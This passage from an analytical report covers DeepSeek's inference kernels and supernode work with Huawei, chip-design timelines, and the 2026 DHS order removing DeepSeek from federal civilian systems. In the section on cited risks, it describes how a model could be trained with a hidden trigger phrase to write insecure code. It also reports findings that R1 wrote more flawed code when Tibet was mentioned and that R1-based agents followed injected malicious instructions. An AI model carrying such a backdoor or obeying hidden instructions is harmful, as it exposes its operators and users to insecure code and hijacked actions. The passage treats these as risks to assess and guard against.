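Both percentages imply a limit of about 432 TFLOP/s. The kernel multiplies 16-bit numbers, so one would expect a limit of about 500 TFLOP/s, half the 950's announced FP8 speed. DeepSeek may have tested a slower variant or counted only the speed the chip can sustain. With a limit of 500, the prefill kernel would still reach 85%, which is very good. These are DeepSeek's own measurements of single kernels, and a complete model also spends time on communication and on many less efficient steps.

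### A 128-chip system and V4.1 Flash

In the same announcement, DeepSeek said it and Huawei had jointly developed a supernode design with 128 Ascend 950 chips and optimised computation and communication for it. It also thanked Huawei's team for its unreserved support. In *对标英伟达CUDA！DeepSeek开源昇腾版“AI工具箱”，性能接近硬件上限*, 龙 called this one of DeepSeek's most direct public statements about the relationship.

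This system has an eighth as many chips as Huawei's 1,024-chip supernode, but that is plenty for inference. At 8 bits each, the 552 billion parameters of V4.1 Flash take up 3% of the memory of 128 950DTs, which leaves most of it for data about users' conversations. A model with 256 experts, like V3, could have two on each chip. A smaller group also has fewer chips that can fail and interrupt the others.

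On 20 October, DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the internal program it uses to run its models, for both Nvidia and Ascend chips, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek开源推理框架DeepInfer，兼容英伟达与昇腾，为V4.1 Flash提供高吞吐低延迟服务* (2026). On 1 December it added the code it uses in production on Ascend, under a licence that allows commercial use. The system was already handling substantial traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026).

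DeepSeek also disclosed two hours of operating data for V4.1 Flash on a machine called 950DT-PC16 UBL128. The "128" probably refers to the number of chips. Prompts averaged 98,440 tokens. Half of users received the first token within 277 milliseconds, and 90% within 459. The rest of each answer followed at about 138 tokens per second. That is fast enough for long tasks with AI agents, which often reread large amounts of text.

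Much of the speed came from caching. When a user continues a conversation, the system can reuse what it has stored about the earlier text instead of processing it again. 凤凰网科技 reported in *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码* (2026) that the cache covered 97.2% of the input, so an average prompt contained only about 2,760 new tokens. Each chip could process 26,030 new tokens per second at full load. DeepSeek's figure of 929,600 also counts cached tokens, which need very little arithmetic.

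DeepSeek compared the 950DT with a competing chip it did not name. 赵 suspects it is Nvidia's B200 or GB200, because DeepSeek's software lists Nvidia's Blackwell generation as the alternative to the Ascend 950. *DeepSeek开源华为昇腾推理代码，单卡每小时收入118元，国产算力大模型全链条跑通* (大G看科技, 2026) is the source of the competing chip's token rate. The FlashMLA figures are for the B200.

| Measure | Ascend | Competing chip or B200 | Ratio |
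|---|---|---|---|
| New input tokens per second per chip | 26,000 | 78,000 | 3.0 |
| Income per chip and hour | 117.9 yuan | 318.1 yuan | 2.7 |
| FlashMLA, prefill | 425 TFLOP/s | 1,350 TFLOP/s | 3.2 |
| FlashMLA, decode | 372 TFLOP/s | 1,024 TFLOP/s | 2.8 |

An Ascend chip therefore does about a third of the Nvidia chip's work. 钛媒体's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* points out that it has only 17.9% of the Nvidia chip's raw computing speed, and credits software for the smaller gap in practice. Software probably explains only part of this, since much of inference depends on memory bandwidth, where Nvidia leads by about a factor of two. 钛媒体 also found that the gap was 7% with eight users and 64% with 256. This fits the earlier decoding arithmetic, since memory bandwidth matters most when a chip serves few users.

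The income figures are based on DeepSeek's off-peak prices (1 yuan per million new input tokens and 0.02 yuan per million cached ones) and an assumed load of 80%. At those prices, a chip used only to process prompts would bring in about 127 yuan an hour. DeepSeek's figure of 117.9 yuan is probably an average that includes the chips that generate the answers.

Profit depends on cost as well as income. 大G看科技 notes that an Ascend chip is the better investment only if its total cost is below 37.1% of its competitor's. According to 雷峰网, which cites Bloomberg, DeepSeek's order for at least 160,000 950DTs is worth $2.56 billion, or at most $16,000 per chip. That is 40% of the $40,000 Epoch AI assumed for a B300, and a B200 probably costs somewhat less. On these rough figures, Nvidia's chip would still be slightly better value, even before counting Ascend's higher power use. But DeepSeek cannot freely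 buy Nvidia's chip, so for much of its capacity the alternative to Ascend is serving fewer users.

### How far this loosens CUDA's hold

CUDA keeps customers with Nvidia mainly because switching chips would mean replacing so much software. DeepSeek presents TileLang as a way to escape this dependence. It said publicly that a new, independent software ecosystem first needs a general high-level language, and that TileLang offers "a simpler programming model" than CUDA, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek partners with Huawei to develop chip programming tools, reducing reliance on Nvidia* (2026).

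雷峰网 reports that a matrix multiplication kernel that usually takes more than 500 lines in CUDA takes just over 30 in TileLang. Shorter kernels leave developers less to rewrite, and they can reuse the overall method even where they have to change the block sizes.

A second advantage is that DeepSeek depends on this software itself. It knows which kernels its next model will need, which a chipmaker's engineers often have to guess, and it can write the Nvidia and Ascend versions together. China AI Dispatch's *The Co-Design* argues that this has already changed model launches, since CANN supported V4 alongside CUDA from the first day. Shan and Patel consider Huawei's software already mature and expect DeepSeek to use mainly Huawei's chips and software by 2028 or even 2027.

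V4-Pro's history on AMD's chips is a good reason for caution. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang*, an AMD MI355X produced 20.4 tokens per second one day after the model's release, which was too slow to be useful. After 26 days it produced 2,256, about 110 times as many. Engineers needed 31 sets of changes to reach that speed, and only one or a few of them involved TileLang. A portable language can shorten such work, but someone who knows the chip still has to find out why each kernel is slow.

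In a recipe for running V4-Flash on an older Ascend server, Huawei's CANN developers cut the time for one step from 30 microseconds to 7.5 by compiling it for inputs of a fixed size. The step took 10 microseconds when the compiled code also had to accept inputs of other sizes. The developers warn that their example is not best practice. A company that copied it without further work would lose some of the chip's speed.

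TileLang also replaces only part of CUDA's software. Its kernels still depend on the chipmaker's own platform, so faults in Huawei's CANN can affect TileLang programs. Training needs a communication library too, and Huawei's HCCL differs from Nvidia's NCCL in how programs call it, how fast it is and how it handles failures. 雷峰网 warns that an error in switching between them could spoil a training run without anyone noticing. DeepSeek had asked chipmakers for better tools to guard against this kind of fault. DeepSeek's release also does not cover CUDA's debuggers, scientific libraries or years of answered questions online.

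There is little sign yet of wide use outside the companies involved. TileLang had about 7,600 stars on GitHub by September 2026, but stars measure interest better than use. Developers associated with SGLang, a widely used inference program, had already written a separate library that is also called *DeepEP-Ascend*, like DeepSeek's. Their version can send tokens to experts in less than 150 microseconds. Huawei also offers other tools, including CANN's *CATLASS*, a set of open-source templates for matrix multiplication. Several competing tools may serve specialists well, but they divide a small group of programmers, whereas CUDA is the obvious choice on Nvidia's chips.

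TileLang may help Nvidia a little. According to 雷峰网, it supports Nvidia's CUDA most completely, also officially supports Ascend, AMD and Apple chips, and relies on separate projects to support several other Chinese chips. A developer who learns TileLang for Ascend can therefore use it on Nvidia's chips too, which would make it easier to switch back if those chips became available.

Dependence on CUDA has probably fallen most for DeepSeek and for companies that want to run its models in China. They now have production code, and DeepSeek's figures suggest that it runs close to the hardware's full speed. A researcher with an unusual model gains much less, because nobody has tuned the kernels it needs. The release includes important parts for training at large scale, but no record of a completed run.

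### From kernels to chip design

Writing a fast kernel also reveals what is wrong with a chip. The programmer uses the chip's arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth to calculate how long a job should take, then measures how long it does take. If it takes longer than calculated, the programmer looks for the part of the chip that is slowing down the others. A better program sometimes fixes the problem, but any delay that remains is a reason to change the hardware.

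FlashMLA reaches 86.1% of the limit in decode, compared with 98.5% in prefill. The stored data about earlier tokens is in FP8 or FP4, and the vector cores have to convert it to 16 bits before the cube cores can multiply it. 东方财富网 reports that this conversion may be too slow to keep the cube cores busy. A designer could add faster conversion circuits to the vector cores, or let the cube cores convert numbers as they arrive.

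If decode became as efficient as prefill, this kernel would take 12.5% less time. The whole model would save about 4% if attention makes up 30% of the time needed for each new token, but just over 1% if it makes up 10%, in which case the same area of silicon might be more useful for something else. A chipmaker can measure the kernel on its own, but it needs a developer like DeepSeek to say how often the kernel will run and whether the next model will still need it.

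The 950 can read memory in smaller pieces, which should likewise help with the scattered data that slowed V4's attention on the 910C, although Huawei must have settled this feature long before V4 came out. Chip designers also run programs on a simulated chip before they have a real one. DeepSeek's libraries give Huawei real kernels for such tests, so it can compare possible designs on work that a major customer does.

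DeepSeek may have given a chipmaker this kind of advice before. According to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek直击核心，交出了国产芯片最需要的命脉* (2026), Kai-Fu Lee, founder of the Chinese AI company 01.AI, said on a podcast that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had visited DeepSeek to ask its engineers technical questions. Lee said the engineers suggested chip design changes to relieve a data-transfer bottleneck. He gave no date, but 凤凰网科技 places the visit around the release of V3 in 2024. The story is second-hand, though it fits the requests DeepSeek published soon afterwards.

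Engineers from DeepSeek and Huawei were solving such problems together by September 2026, as their work on the 128-chip system shows. That work concerned a chip Huawei was already producing, so any circuit changes would have to wait for later generations, which DeepSeek was reportedly helping to shape.

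## October 2026: the report that DeepSeek is shaping the chips

The evidence that DeepSeek is helping to design later Ascend chips comes mainly from one article in The Information, published on 19 October 2026, which relied on two unnamed people. EconoTimes summarised it the same day and included no comment from DeepSeek or Huawei. Hess also described the collaboration as reported, so the wider coverage does not provide a second source.

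### The claims one by one

Some of the claims have more support from elsewhere than others.

| Reported claim | Other evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek is helping to shape future Ascend chips | DeepSeek has confirmed joint work on a supernode, but not on a chip |
| The relationship is closer than a normal one between supplier and customer | An unnamed person called it very close in December |
| Huawei engineers work in DeepSeek's offices | None for 2026, though Huawei also sent engineers in 2025 |
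| They work on computation, data transfer between chips and training efficiency | DeepSeek had published requests in all three areas |
| DeepSeek will begin training on the 950DT by the end of 2026 | Liang reportedly told investors that he expected training chips from the fourth quarter |
| DeepSeek will get most of the 960DTs, with deliveries from the first quarter of 2027 | Huawei's roadmap gives the same date but names no customers |
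| DeepSeek is still trying to obtain Nvidia chips | Liang reportedly said that it could not buy enough chips |

The December remark comes from 凤凰网科技, which also quoted someone close to DeepSeek as saying that work with Ascend and other Chinese chips was one of the company's priorities for the year. Neither person mentioned chip design. The Information made Liang's remark about training chips public in September. That article also cited two people, who may have been the same two.

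The presence of Huawei's engineers is weak evidence by itself. Huawei also had engineers on site in 2025, and DeepSeek still could not complete a training run for R2, Tom's Hardware reported. That team was trying to make a finished chip work, while the engineers in the October report were tasked with improving chip designs according to DeepSeek's technical requirements.

Sharing an office would help with this task, because simulating a planned chip is very slow. If the simulator is a million times slower than the chip, it takes 17 minutes to simulate one millisecond of work and 116 days to simulate a 10-second training step. So the engineers have to choose a few short pieces that represent the whole job, and the people who wrote the model know best which pieces to pick. DeepSeek could also show Huawei an unreleased model without sending any files out of the building.

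The date for training on the 950DT was realistic in terms of hardware. In June, TrendForce's *Huawei Brings Forward Ascend 950DT Deployment to August* (2026) named DeepSeek as a likely early user, and by 1 December DeepSeek was using 950DTs to answer users' questions. But EconoTimes's version of the claim doesn't specify which model DeepSeek would train or whether "training" meant pre-training. A small post-training run in December would make the claim true but wouldn't show much.

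The reported delivery date for the 960DT matches the one Huawei's Wang Tao announced at the conference on 17 September 2026, when he said development was going better than expected, according to 李. dpa-AFX's *Huawei Moves Up Ascend 960DT AI Chip Launch To Q1 2027* (2026) gave the same date in English that week. The date was therefore public a month before the October report, so the match does not show that the two sources had inside knowledge.

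Delivering the chip in the same quarter it becomes ready leaves almost no room for delay, and supernodes with the 960 will come only later in the year. DeepSeek would probably receive a modest number of chips at first, which it could use to adapt its kernels and make short test runs. "Most" of such a batch might be only a few thousand chips. Allocating them is also more a sales decision than an engineering one. A chipmaker may well send its first chips to the customer who is best at finding faults in them, whether or not that customer helped with the design.

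Remarks that Liang reportedly made to investors at a closed meeting in July help explain DeepSeek's continued interest in Nvidia. They appear in *deepseek为什么要在此时拥抱华为？* (2026), a commentary on the news site 钛媒体 by a writer using the name 影子备忘录. DeepSeek then had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips. Liang estimated that training a top model might take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300s or 200,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950s. At that ratio, DeepSeek would need 20,000 fewer Ascend 950s if it had 5,000 GB300s.

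### Joint work before October

DeepSeek may have been setting targets for Huawei's hardware almost two years before the report. On 3 December 2024, Liang met Huawei's engineers in Guangzhou to discuss how to run DeepSeek's next model on an Ascend supernode. He asked for 100 PFLOP/s from the A3 supernode, and they replied that this was unprecedented but that they were confident of reaching it. 字母榜's *DeepSeek横空出世前夜，梁文锋密会华为昇腾* (2026) retells this account from a book about Ascend by Fang Xingdong of Zhejiang University.

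The A3 supernode's top speed is about 300 PFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so Liang probably meant its speed on real work. Huawei could meet such a target with better software, without changing the chip.

Fang interviewed nearly a hundred people for the book and settled its title with Eric Xu, so he had excellent access but is not a detached observer. He told 字母榜 that the two companies now give each other their requirements throughout development, instead of adapting software to a finished product. He also pointed out that export controls prevent Nvidia from telling Chinese customers about its next chips in advance. A developer that knows its next chip's design early can choose its model's number formats and expert sizes to suit, so DeepSeek would gain from the exchange even if Huawei changed nothing.

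DeepSeek's statement of 30 September that it was developing a 128-chip supernode with Huawei is better evidence because the company made it publicly. Three weeks earlier, 电脑商情在线's *DeepSeek数据中心被曝将采购16万颗昇腾950DT芯片* (2026) and 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026) had reported that the two companies were jointly defining a supernode. Both described it as designed to process long texts quickly and cheaply, and able to grow into clusters of more than 10,000 chips. The two passages are worded almost identically, so they probably come from one source.

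According to 影子备忘录, a single layer of switches connects this machine's 128 chips at 3.2 terabits per second, and a separate two-layer network can connect about 256,000 chips. The 3.2 terabits per second, which equals 400 gigabytes per second, may be the speed for each chip. DeepSeek's communication library reached 375 gigabytes per second when it sent tokens to experts and 347 when it collected the results, or 94% and 87% of that speed, which supports this reading.

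This is about 40% of the 1,000 gigabytes per second in each direction that Huawei's roadmap implies for the 950, but 2.5 times the 163 that V4-Pro's expert traffic needs by DeepSeek's formula. The joint design seems to follow DeepSeek's advice not to build faster links than the traffic requires. Its single layer of switches also shortens the path between chips, which reduces the delays that DeepSeek had complained about. Cost or a shortage of parts could also explain the slower links, but the machine fits DeepSeek's published views more closely than the chip inside it does.

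DeepSeek also had access to software that other customers could not yet get. 网易智能's *DeepSeek开源昇腾基础组件，联手华为优化128卡超节点* (2026) reports, based on the communication library's documentation, that DeepSeek ran its tests with a proof-of-concept version of Huawei's hardware development kit and some extra manual settings. Huawei planned to include the settings needed for full link speed in a later commercial version. Such kits contain drivers and firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, which Huawei can change long after finishing the chip.

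### How much influence a customer can have

Customers influence chips to very different degrees. The table goes from the least influence to the most.

| Degree | What the customer does | Evidence for DeepSeek and Huawei |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | reports faults and slow operations on existing chips | strong, from the joint work on kernels |
| Written requirements | lists what a future chip should do, and leaves the decisions to the chipmaker | DeepSeek's published lists, which it addressed to all chipmakers, and Liang's reported target for the supernode |
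| Engineers on site | works through real models and tests with the chipmaker's staff | two unnamed people |
| Joint architecture | helps decide how to divide the silicon among arithmetic, memory and links | public for the 128-chip supernode, only reported for chips |
| Own chip | owns the design and hires others to complete and produce it | a report in July about a separate inference chip |

The biggest step is from stating requirements to working on the architecture. A customer can ask for more arithmetic, faster memory and faster links all at once, but someone working on the architecture has to give up some of one to get more of another.

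If the arithmetic units take up 50% of a die and the links 10%, halving the links frees 5% of the die, enough for 10% more arithmetic units. On a chip like the 950DT, link bandwidth would drop to about 500 gigabytes per second in each direction, while V4-Pro's expert traffic would need about 180 at the higher arithmetic speed. DeepSeek would gain from this change, but a developer that splits every layer over many chips might lose, because its chips exchange far more data. Huawei has to decide whose models matter more, and DeepSeek could help with that decision only if it saw Huawei's plans and estimates.

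DeepSeek can fairly be called a co-designer of the 128-chip supernode and its software. It has described this work publicly, and anyone can inspect the code. Shan and Patel also describe an exchange between the two companies, but one that takes place through the language for writing kernels. For the chips themselves, the evidence supports a weaker claim, that DeepSeek is an unusually influential customer and may also be taking part in decisions about the architecture. "Shaping the design" could mean joint architecture work, or it could mean that Huawei takes DeepSeek's detailed requirements seriously.

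Huawei has good reason to involve DeepSeek this closely. Wang said in September that Huawei's own Pangu models would focus on making its products smarter, according to 董, so the company needs someone else to test its chips with the most demanding models. But Wang also wants Ascend to support the training of all mainstream models, so a chip that suited only DeepSeek would be a poor product for Huawei. An engineer who works on AI infrastructure told 凤凰网科技 that chipmakers and model developers usually cannot adapt fully to each other, because every developer's business is different and the work would increase sharply.

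### Google, Anthropic and OpenAI

American AI developers are at different points on this scale. Google designs its own accelerators, called TPUs, and trains its Gemini models on them. Its chip architects and model developers work for the same company, so they can share plans freely, and Google can build features that few other customers would want. It still relies on outside firms such as Broadcom for part of the detailed design and on TSMC for production.

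The closest parallel to DeepSeek's work with Huawei is Anthropic's work with Amazon, whose subsidiary Annapurna Labs designs the Trainium accelerators. In November 2024 Anthropic announced that it was working closely with Annapurna on future generations of Trainium. It also said its engineers wrote low-level kernels for the chips and contributed to Amazon's software. DeepSeek does much the same for Ascend. The main difference is that Anthropic has publicly confirmed working on future chips, whereas DeepSeek has confirmed only the supernode and the software. Amazon is also a large investor in Anthropic, so if better chips lead to better models, it gains through both its chip business and its stake.

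OpenAI went further in October 2025, when it announced that it would design its own accelerators and that Broadcom would help develop and deploy them. The inference chip they developed is called Jalapeño, according to 影子备忘录. If the July report is right, DeepSeek's project to build its own inference chip is more like this arrangement than its work with Huawei is.

### How long it takes to make a chip

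When advice arrives matters as much as the customer's influence. Engineers begin a chip project with the architecture, choosing the number of cores, the number formats, the memory and the links. They then describe the circuits in a special programming language and test them extensively, because a mistake found later can cause months of delay. Next they lay out the chip, placing billions of transistors and the wires between them. Finally, the company sends the finished plans to the factory, a step called tape-out.

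The factory builds the chip layer by layer. As a rule of thumb, each layer takes slightly more than a day, so a chip with 80 layers takes about three months. SMIC probably needs longer for a comparable chip because it cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines and has to form some layers in several steps. The first samples, called first silicon, almost always have faults. Engineers work around some of them in software and fix others in a revised design. The factory starts making the chip in large numbers only after that.

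These are rough industry figures for a large AI chip.

| Stage | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Architecture | 6–12 months |
| Circuit design and testing | 9–15 months |
| Layout, up to tape-out | 3–6 months |
| Production and packaging of first samples | 4–5 months |
| Tests and corrections | 4–9 months |
| Start of production to large deliveries | 4–6 months |

From the end of the architecture stage to large deliveries, this adds up to 24 to 41 months, so a company that brings out a new chip every year, as Huawei intends to, must work on two or three generations at once. Some projects are faster because the stages overlap. Google's engineers designed, built and installed their first TPU in 15 months, but it was a much simpler chip and only for inference.

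### Which chips DeepSeek could still change

Huawei has not published when it fixed or will fix each architecture, but subtracting 24 to 41 months from its dates for the chips gives an estimate. The new roadmap gives only a year for the 970 and 980, so the table assumes the fourth quarter.

| Chip | Huawei's date | Architecture probably fixed between |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR and 950DT | Q1 2026 for the 950PR | late 2022 and early 2024 |
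| 960DT | Q1 2027 | late 2023 and early 2025 |
| 960PR | Q3 2027 | early 2024 and mid-2025 |
| 970 | 2028 | mid-2025 and late 2026 |
| 980 | 2029 | mid-2026 and late 2027 |

The 950DT shares its compute die with the 950PR, so Huawei had very probably fixed its architecture before Liang's meeting in Guangzhou and DeepSeek's first published list of requests, both in December 2024. Anything DeepSeek's engineers said in 2026 came too late to change that die.

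For the 960DT, the meeting and the first list came at the very end of the estimated period, though they could have had some effect if Huawei worked quickly. But the speed, memory capacity and memory bandwidth that Huawei gave for the 960DT in September 2026 are the same as those it had announced for the 960 a year earlier, despite another year of work with DeepSeek. Huawei also brought the chip forward by three quarters, which is hard to do while redesigning it. The engineers in DeepSeek's offices therefore probably contributed little to the circuits of the chip that DeepSeek is due to receive first.

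Huawei sometimes changes its plans, as when it doubled the planned FP4 speed of the 960PR. DeepSeek would benefit from the change, but Huawei had reason enough to make it without DeepSeek's advice, because the B300 has extra FP4 circuits.

The 970 and 980 are better candidates for DeepSeek's influence. How much DeepSeek could affect the 970 depends on when Huawei's engineers moved in, and EconoTimes gives no starting date. If they arrived early in 2026, important decisions may still have been open, but most were probably settled by October. The 980's architecture was probably still at an early stage.

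Some of DeepSeek's requests can also take effect after the architecture is fixed:

- More exact running totals, circuits that multiply FP4 by FP8 and a separate engine for communication all require new circuits, so they have to wait for a later chip.
- More power headroom partly depends on cooling, the power supply and the limits set in firmware. Huawei could still provide some of it for the 960DT.
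- Checksums and tools for finding faulty chips can be entirely software, and Huawei could offer them for chips it has already sold.

Advising on a distant generation is difficult because DeepSeek's needs can change a good deal before the chip is ready. A circuit built around V3's limit on servers per token, for example, would have been useless for V4, which dropped the limit. If Huawei fixes an architecture at the end of 2026, the chip will run models that appear in late 2028 or later. DeepSeek took 16 months to get from V3 to the preview of V4, so the first of those models might be two generations after V4. Programmable features are safer, and DeepSeek has requested several, such as letting programmers choose the precision of running totals.

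### The reported work and DeepSeek's published requests

The three areas of work in the October report match requests DeepSeek had already made publicly. On computation, it had asked for more precise sums and for matrix units that apply scaling factors themselves. On data transfer, it had asked for shorter delays and one network instead of two. These changes would make training more efficient, as would detecting errors that otherwise go unnoticed.

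This match is suggestive, but it does not prove that Huawei adopted any particular request. Almost every developer of large models wants faster arithmetic, faster links and more efficient training, and the three areas cover nearly any improvement to an AI chip.

Once the 960DT is on sale, anyone who has one can test whether it loses small numbers when adding them to a large running total, as the H800 does. If it doesn't, that would show that the chip has the accuracy DeepSeek wanted, but not that Huawei built it that way because DeepSeek asked.

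The 970's link speed may be a clearer sign of DeepSeek's influence. Huawei's 2025 plan lists the chip at 4 PFLOP/s at FP8, with links that probably carry about 2,000 gigabytes per second in each direction. By DeepSeek's formula, a chip with that much compute would need only about 650 gigabytes per second for expert traffic like V4-Pro's. Chipmakers generally advertise faster links with each generation, so if Huawei kept the 970's links at the 960's speed and used the space for more arithmetic, DeepSeek's advice would be a likely reason.

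## October 2026: the US order removing DeepSeek from federal civilian systems

On 19 October 2026, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) made public an order telling civilian federal agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove any they already use. The Information reported on DeepSeek's chip work with Huawei the same day, but DHS had issued the order almost three months earlier, so the order was not a response to the report.

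### An order from July

The cover of Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01 gives 24 July as the release date. DHS filed a notice of the order on 19 October, and the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, published it the next day, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies*, dates the letter from Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin to 26 June. July is better supported because the Associated Press also gave that month, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*. Chen (2026), in *Homeland Security bans DeepSeek use in federal civilian agencies*, noted that the news came a couple of days after DeepSeek released a new model, but the order predates that release.

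DHS acted under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The law grew out of a 2017 DHS directive telling agencies to stop using software from the Russian security company Kaspersky, according to Mondaq's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG*. The law set up a regular procedure for such cases, run by a council of several agencies.

Anyone inside or outside the government can refer a supplier to the council. The council reviews public and non-public information and may recommend exclusion, which bars further purchases, or removal, which requires agencies to replace what they already have. The supplier normally has 30 days to object. The Secretary of Homeland Security then decides for civilian agencies, the Secretary of Defense for the military and the Director of National Intelligence for the intelligence agencies (Inside Government Contracts,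 *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act*, 2025). The supplier can ask a federal appeals court to review an order.

The government has rarely used this power. The first order came in 2025, when the Director of National Intelligence excluded the Swiss cybersecurity company Acronis from the intelligence agencies' purchases.

### What agencies have to do

Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) gives the fullest account of the order's wording. The order requires civilian agencies to exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from all purchases, including those made through approved-product lists and online marketplaces. Agencies must also remove these products from their systems, along with "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". Both requirements took effect immediately after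 DHS issued the order.

Before the order, each agency decided for itself whether to block DeepSeek. The Commerce Department, for example, confirmed in 2025 that it had done so, according to Johnson. The order replaces those decisions with one rule for the whole civilian government.

The order does not apply to national security systems, which handle intelligence, military and similar work, or to systems for a particularly sensitive class of intelligence. The 2018 law leaves military and intelligence systems to the other two officials, which narrows this gap. But some civilian agencies also run national security systems, and the order doesn't cover those either.

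An agency that cannot comply at once may ask for an exception, but it must apply in writing "within 60 days of the issuance of this order" and give a compelling reason, such as harm to an essential task. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides each request. TechSpot reports that agencies can also ask for more time.

Sixty days from 24 July ended on 22 September, 27 days before DHS filed the notice. If the period ran from publication on 20 October, it would end on 19 December. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice gives no method for counting the days, but "issuance" most naturally refers to July. Johnson writes that agencies must apply 60 days in advance, which does not match the order's wording.

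The late publication made little difference to agencies that received the order in July, but it left their suppliers worse off. If a company first heard of the order in October, the agency it supplied could no longer request an exception, unless CISA accepted late requests.

Mullin also encouraged agencies to watch the traffic in and out of their networks until they had removed DeepSeek, and to keep better records of data leaving their systems.

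### The cited risks in two cases

Mullin's reasons mostly concern data that reaches DeepSeek, so whether they apply depends on how an agency uses the model. DeepSeek's own app sends an employee's questions to DeepSeek's servers. If an American company runs the open weights on its own servers instead, the questions go only to that company.

| Risk that DHS cites | DeepSeek's own app | Open weights on an American server |
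|---|---|---|
| Servers are in China | applies | does not apply |
| Chinese authorities can obtain company data | applies | does not apply to data that stays on the server |
| DeepSeek collects personal details and tracks users | applies | does not apply, though the American operator may do the same |
| Prompts may carry sensitive data to China | applies | does not apply unless other software sends the data on |
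| The iOS app has critical flaws | applies unless DeepSeek has fixed them | does not apply |
| The models may contain malware or other weaknesses | possible | possible |

The case against the app is strong. DeepSeek's privacy policy, one of the documents DHS cites, says the company stores users' data in China. Chinese law gives the state wide powers to demand such data, and a contract with an American agency could not override those powers. The risk is serious even without proof that the Chinese government has obtained anything from DeepSeek.

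Some of these concerns apply to any outside AI service, as Johnson notes. According to TechSpot, the House of Representatives banned Microsoft's Copilot in April 2024 because it might send congressional data to unapproved cloud services, then introduced it in September 2025 with extra legal and data protections. A court can enforce such protections against an American supplier. DeepSeek could offer the same terms for its own service, but American officials would have little reason to trust them.

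The evidence about the iOS app comes from a February 2025 analysis by the security company NowSecure, probably the one DHS cites. It found that the app sent some data without encryption and used an outdated encryption method with a fixed key. Anyone on the same network might have been able to read part of the traffic. DeepSeek could have fixed these faults in the 17 months before DHS issued its order, so the location of the servers is a more lasting objection.

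For open weights, only the last risk in the table remains. The parameters are numbers, so they cannot open a network connection or read a file. However, a downloaded model can carry ordinary malware if it includes program code, and files in one older parameter format can run hidden commands when opened. DeepSeek publishes its weights in a newer format, safetensors, which holds only numbers and a description of them. An operator can read the accompanying code before running it.

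A harmful habit in the parameters themselves would be much harder to find. A developer could train a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appears in the prompt, and to behave normally otherwise. DeepSeek's V3 splits text into about 129,000 different tokens, so a phrase of three tokens has

129,000³ ≈ 2.1 × 10^15

possible forms. Testing a million of them per second would take about 68 years. Researchers can look for such habits in cleverer ways, but they cannot rule them out. The danger also grows when the model works as an agent, because an agent can run programs and send messages. An operator can limit the damage by restricting what the agent may do and which outside addresses it can reach.

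There is some evidence of weaknesses in DeepSeek's open weights, though not of deliberate sabotage. In November 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19% of its tests. When the prompt mentioned Tibet, which had nothing to do with the task, the share rose to 27%. CrowdStrike thought this was more likely a side effect of training the model to follow the Chinese government's views than a planned attack. That autumn the US standards institute NIST found that agents based on a later version of R1 were 12 times as likely as agents based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions hidden in the material they were working on.

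These results would have supported DHS's warning about the models better than the evidence it cited. The Stochastic Parrot's *DeepSeek Order* (2026), a machine-written analysis of the order's text, found that the sentence about malware cites only the study of the iOS app, and that the footnotes include neither of NIST's two evaluations of DeepSeek's models. A flaw in a phone app is not evidence about model weights running on an American server. The 2018 law lets the council use non-public information, so it may have seen better evidence that DHS did not publish.

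A ban on the app and on DeepSeek's online service would have dealt with most of the cited risks. DHS can still defend the wider ban on practical grounds. Enforcing a single rule is easier than checking how hundreds of offices have set up their servers, and agencies can choose from many other models.

### "Developed using DeepSeek implementations"

The breadth of the ban depends on a phrase that DHS did not define. The order also never uses the word "weights", according to The Stochastic Parrot. The phrase could cover products with very different connections to DeepSeek:

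- A chatbot under an American brand that passes its users' questions to DeepSeek's servers. The order almost certainly covers this, and the data risk is the same as with DeepSeek's app.
- A service that runs V4's open weights on American servers. This is probably the main case DHS had in mind, as the service is built directly on DeepSeek's model.
- A model that another company has made by training DeepSeek's weights further. The new parameters still come from DeepSeek's, so the order probably covers it too.
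- A model that another company has trained on answers from a DeepSeek model. It contains none of DeepSeek's parameters, and the wording could be read either way.
- An American model that runs on software containing DeepSeek's kernels. vLLM, for instance, can use DeepSeek's matrix multiplication library. A literal reading might include it, although none of the cited risks has much to do with such code.
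- An ordinary program that a contractor's employee wrote with DeepSeek's help. The finished program contains no DeepSeek model, but someone did develop it using one.

A Senate bill, Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, uses narrower wording. It covers the DeepSeek application and any successor "application or service developed or provided by High Flyer" or a company it owns. An American company's product built on DeepSeek's open weights would arguably fall outside that definition, because neither High-Flyer nor DeepSeek provides the product.

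The uncertainty matters most to contractors. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that FAR 52.204-30, the standard contract clause for such orders, forbids contractors to supply a banned product to the government or use one in carrying out the contract. Contractors must also check SAM.gov, the government's website for suppliers, for new orders during the contract. A revision of the purchasing rules has since moved the requirements for carrying out these orders to FAR 40.204-1, according to OPM, the federal personnel office.

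After the Acronis order, contractors could only speculate about what counts as "use", according to an article in the National Law Review. The DeepSeek order adds a second unclear term. Suppose an engineering firm writes a report for an agency, and one employee asks a DeepSeek model on the firm's own server to shorten a paragraph. The firm has probably used a banned product on the contract, even though no data left the building and the report contains no software. The clause doesn't apply if the same employee uses the model for a private customer.

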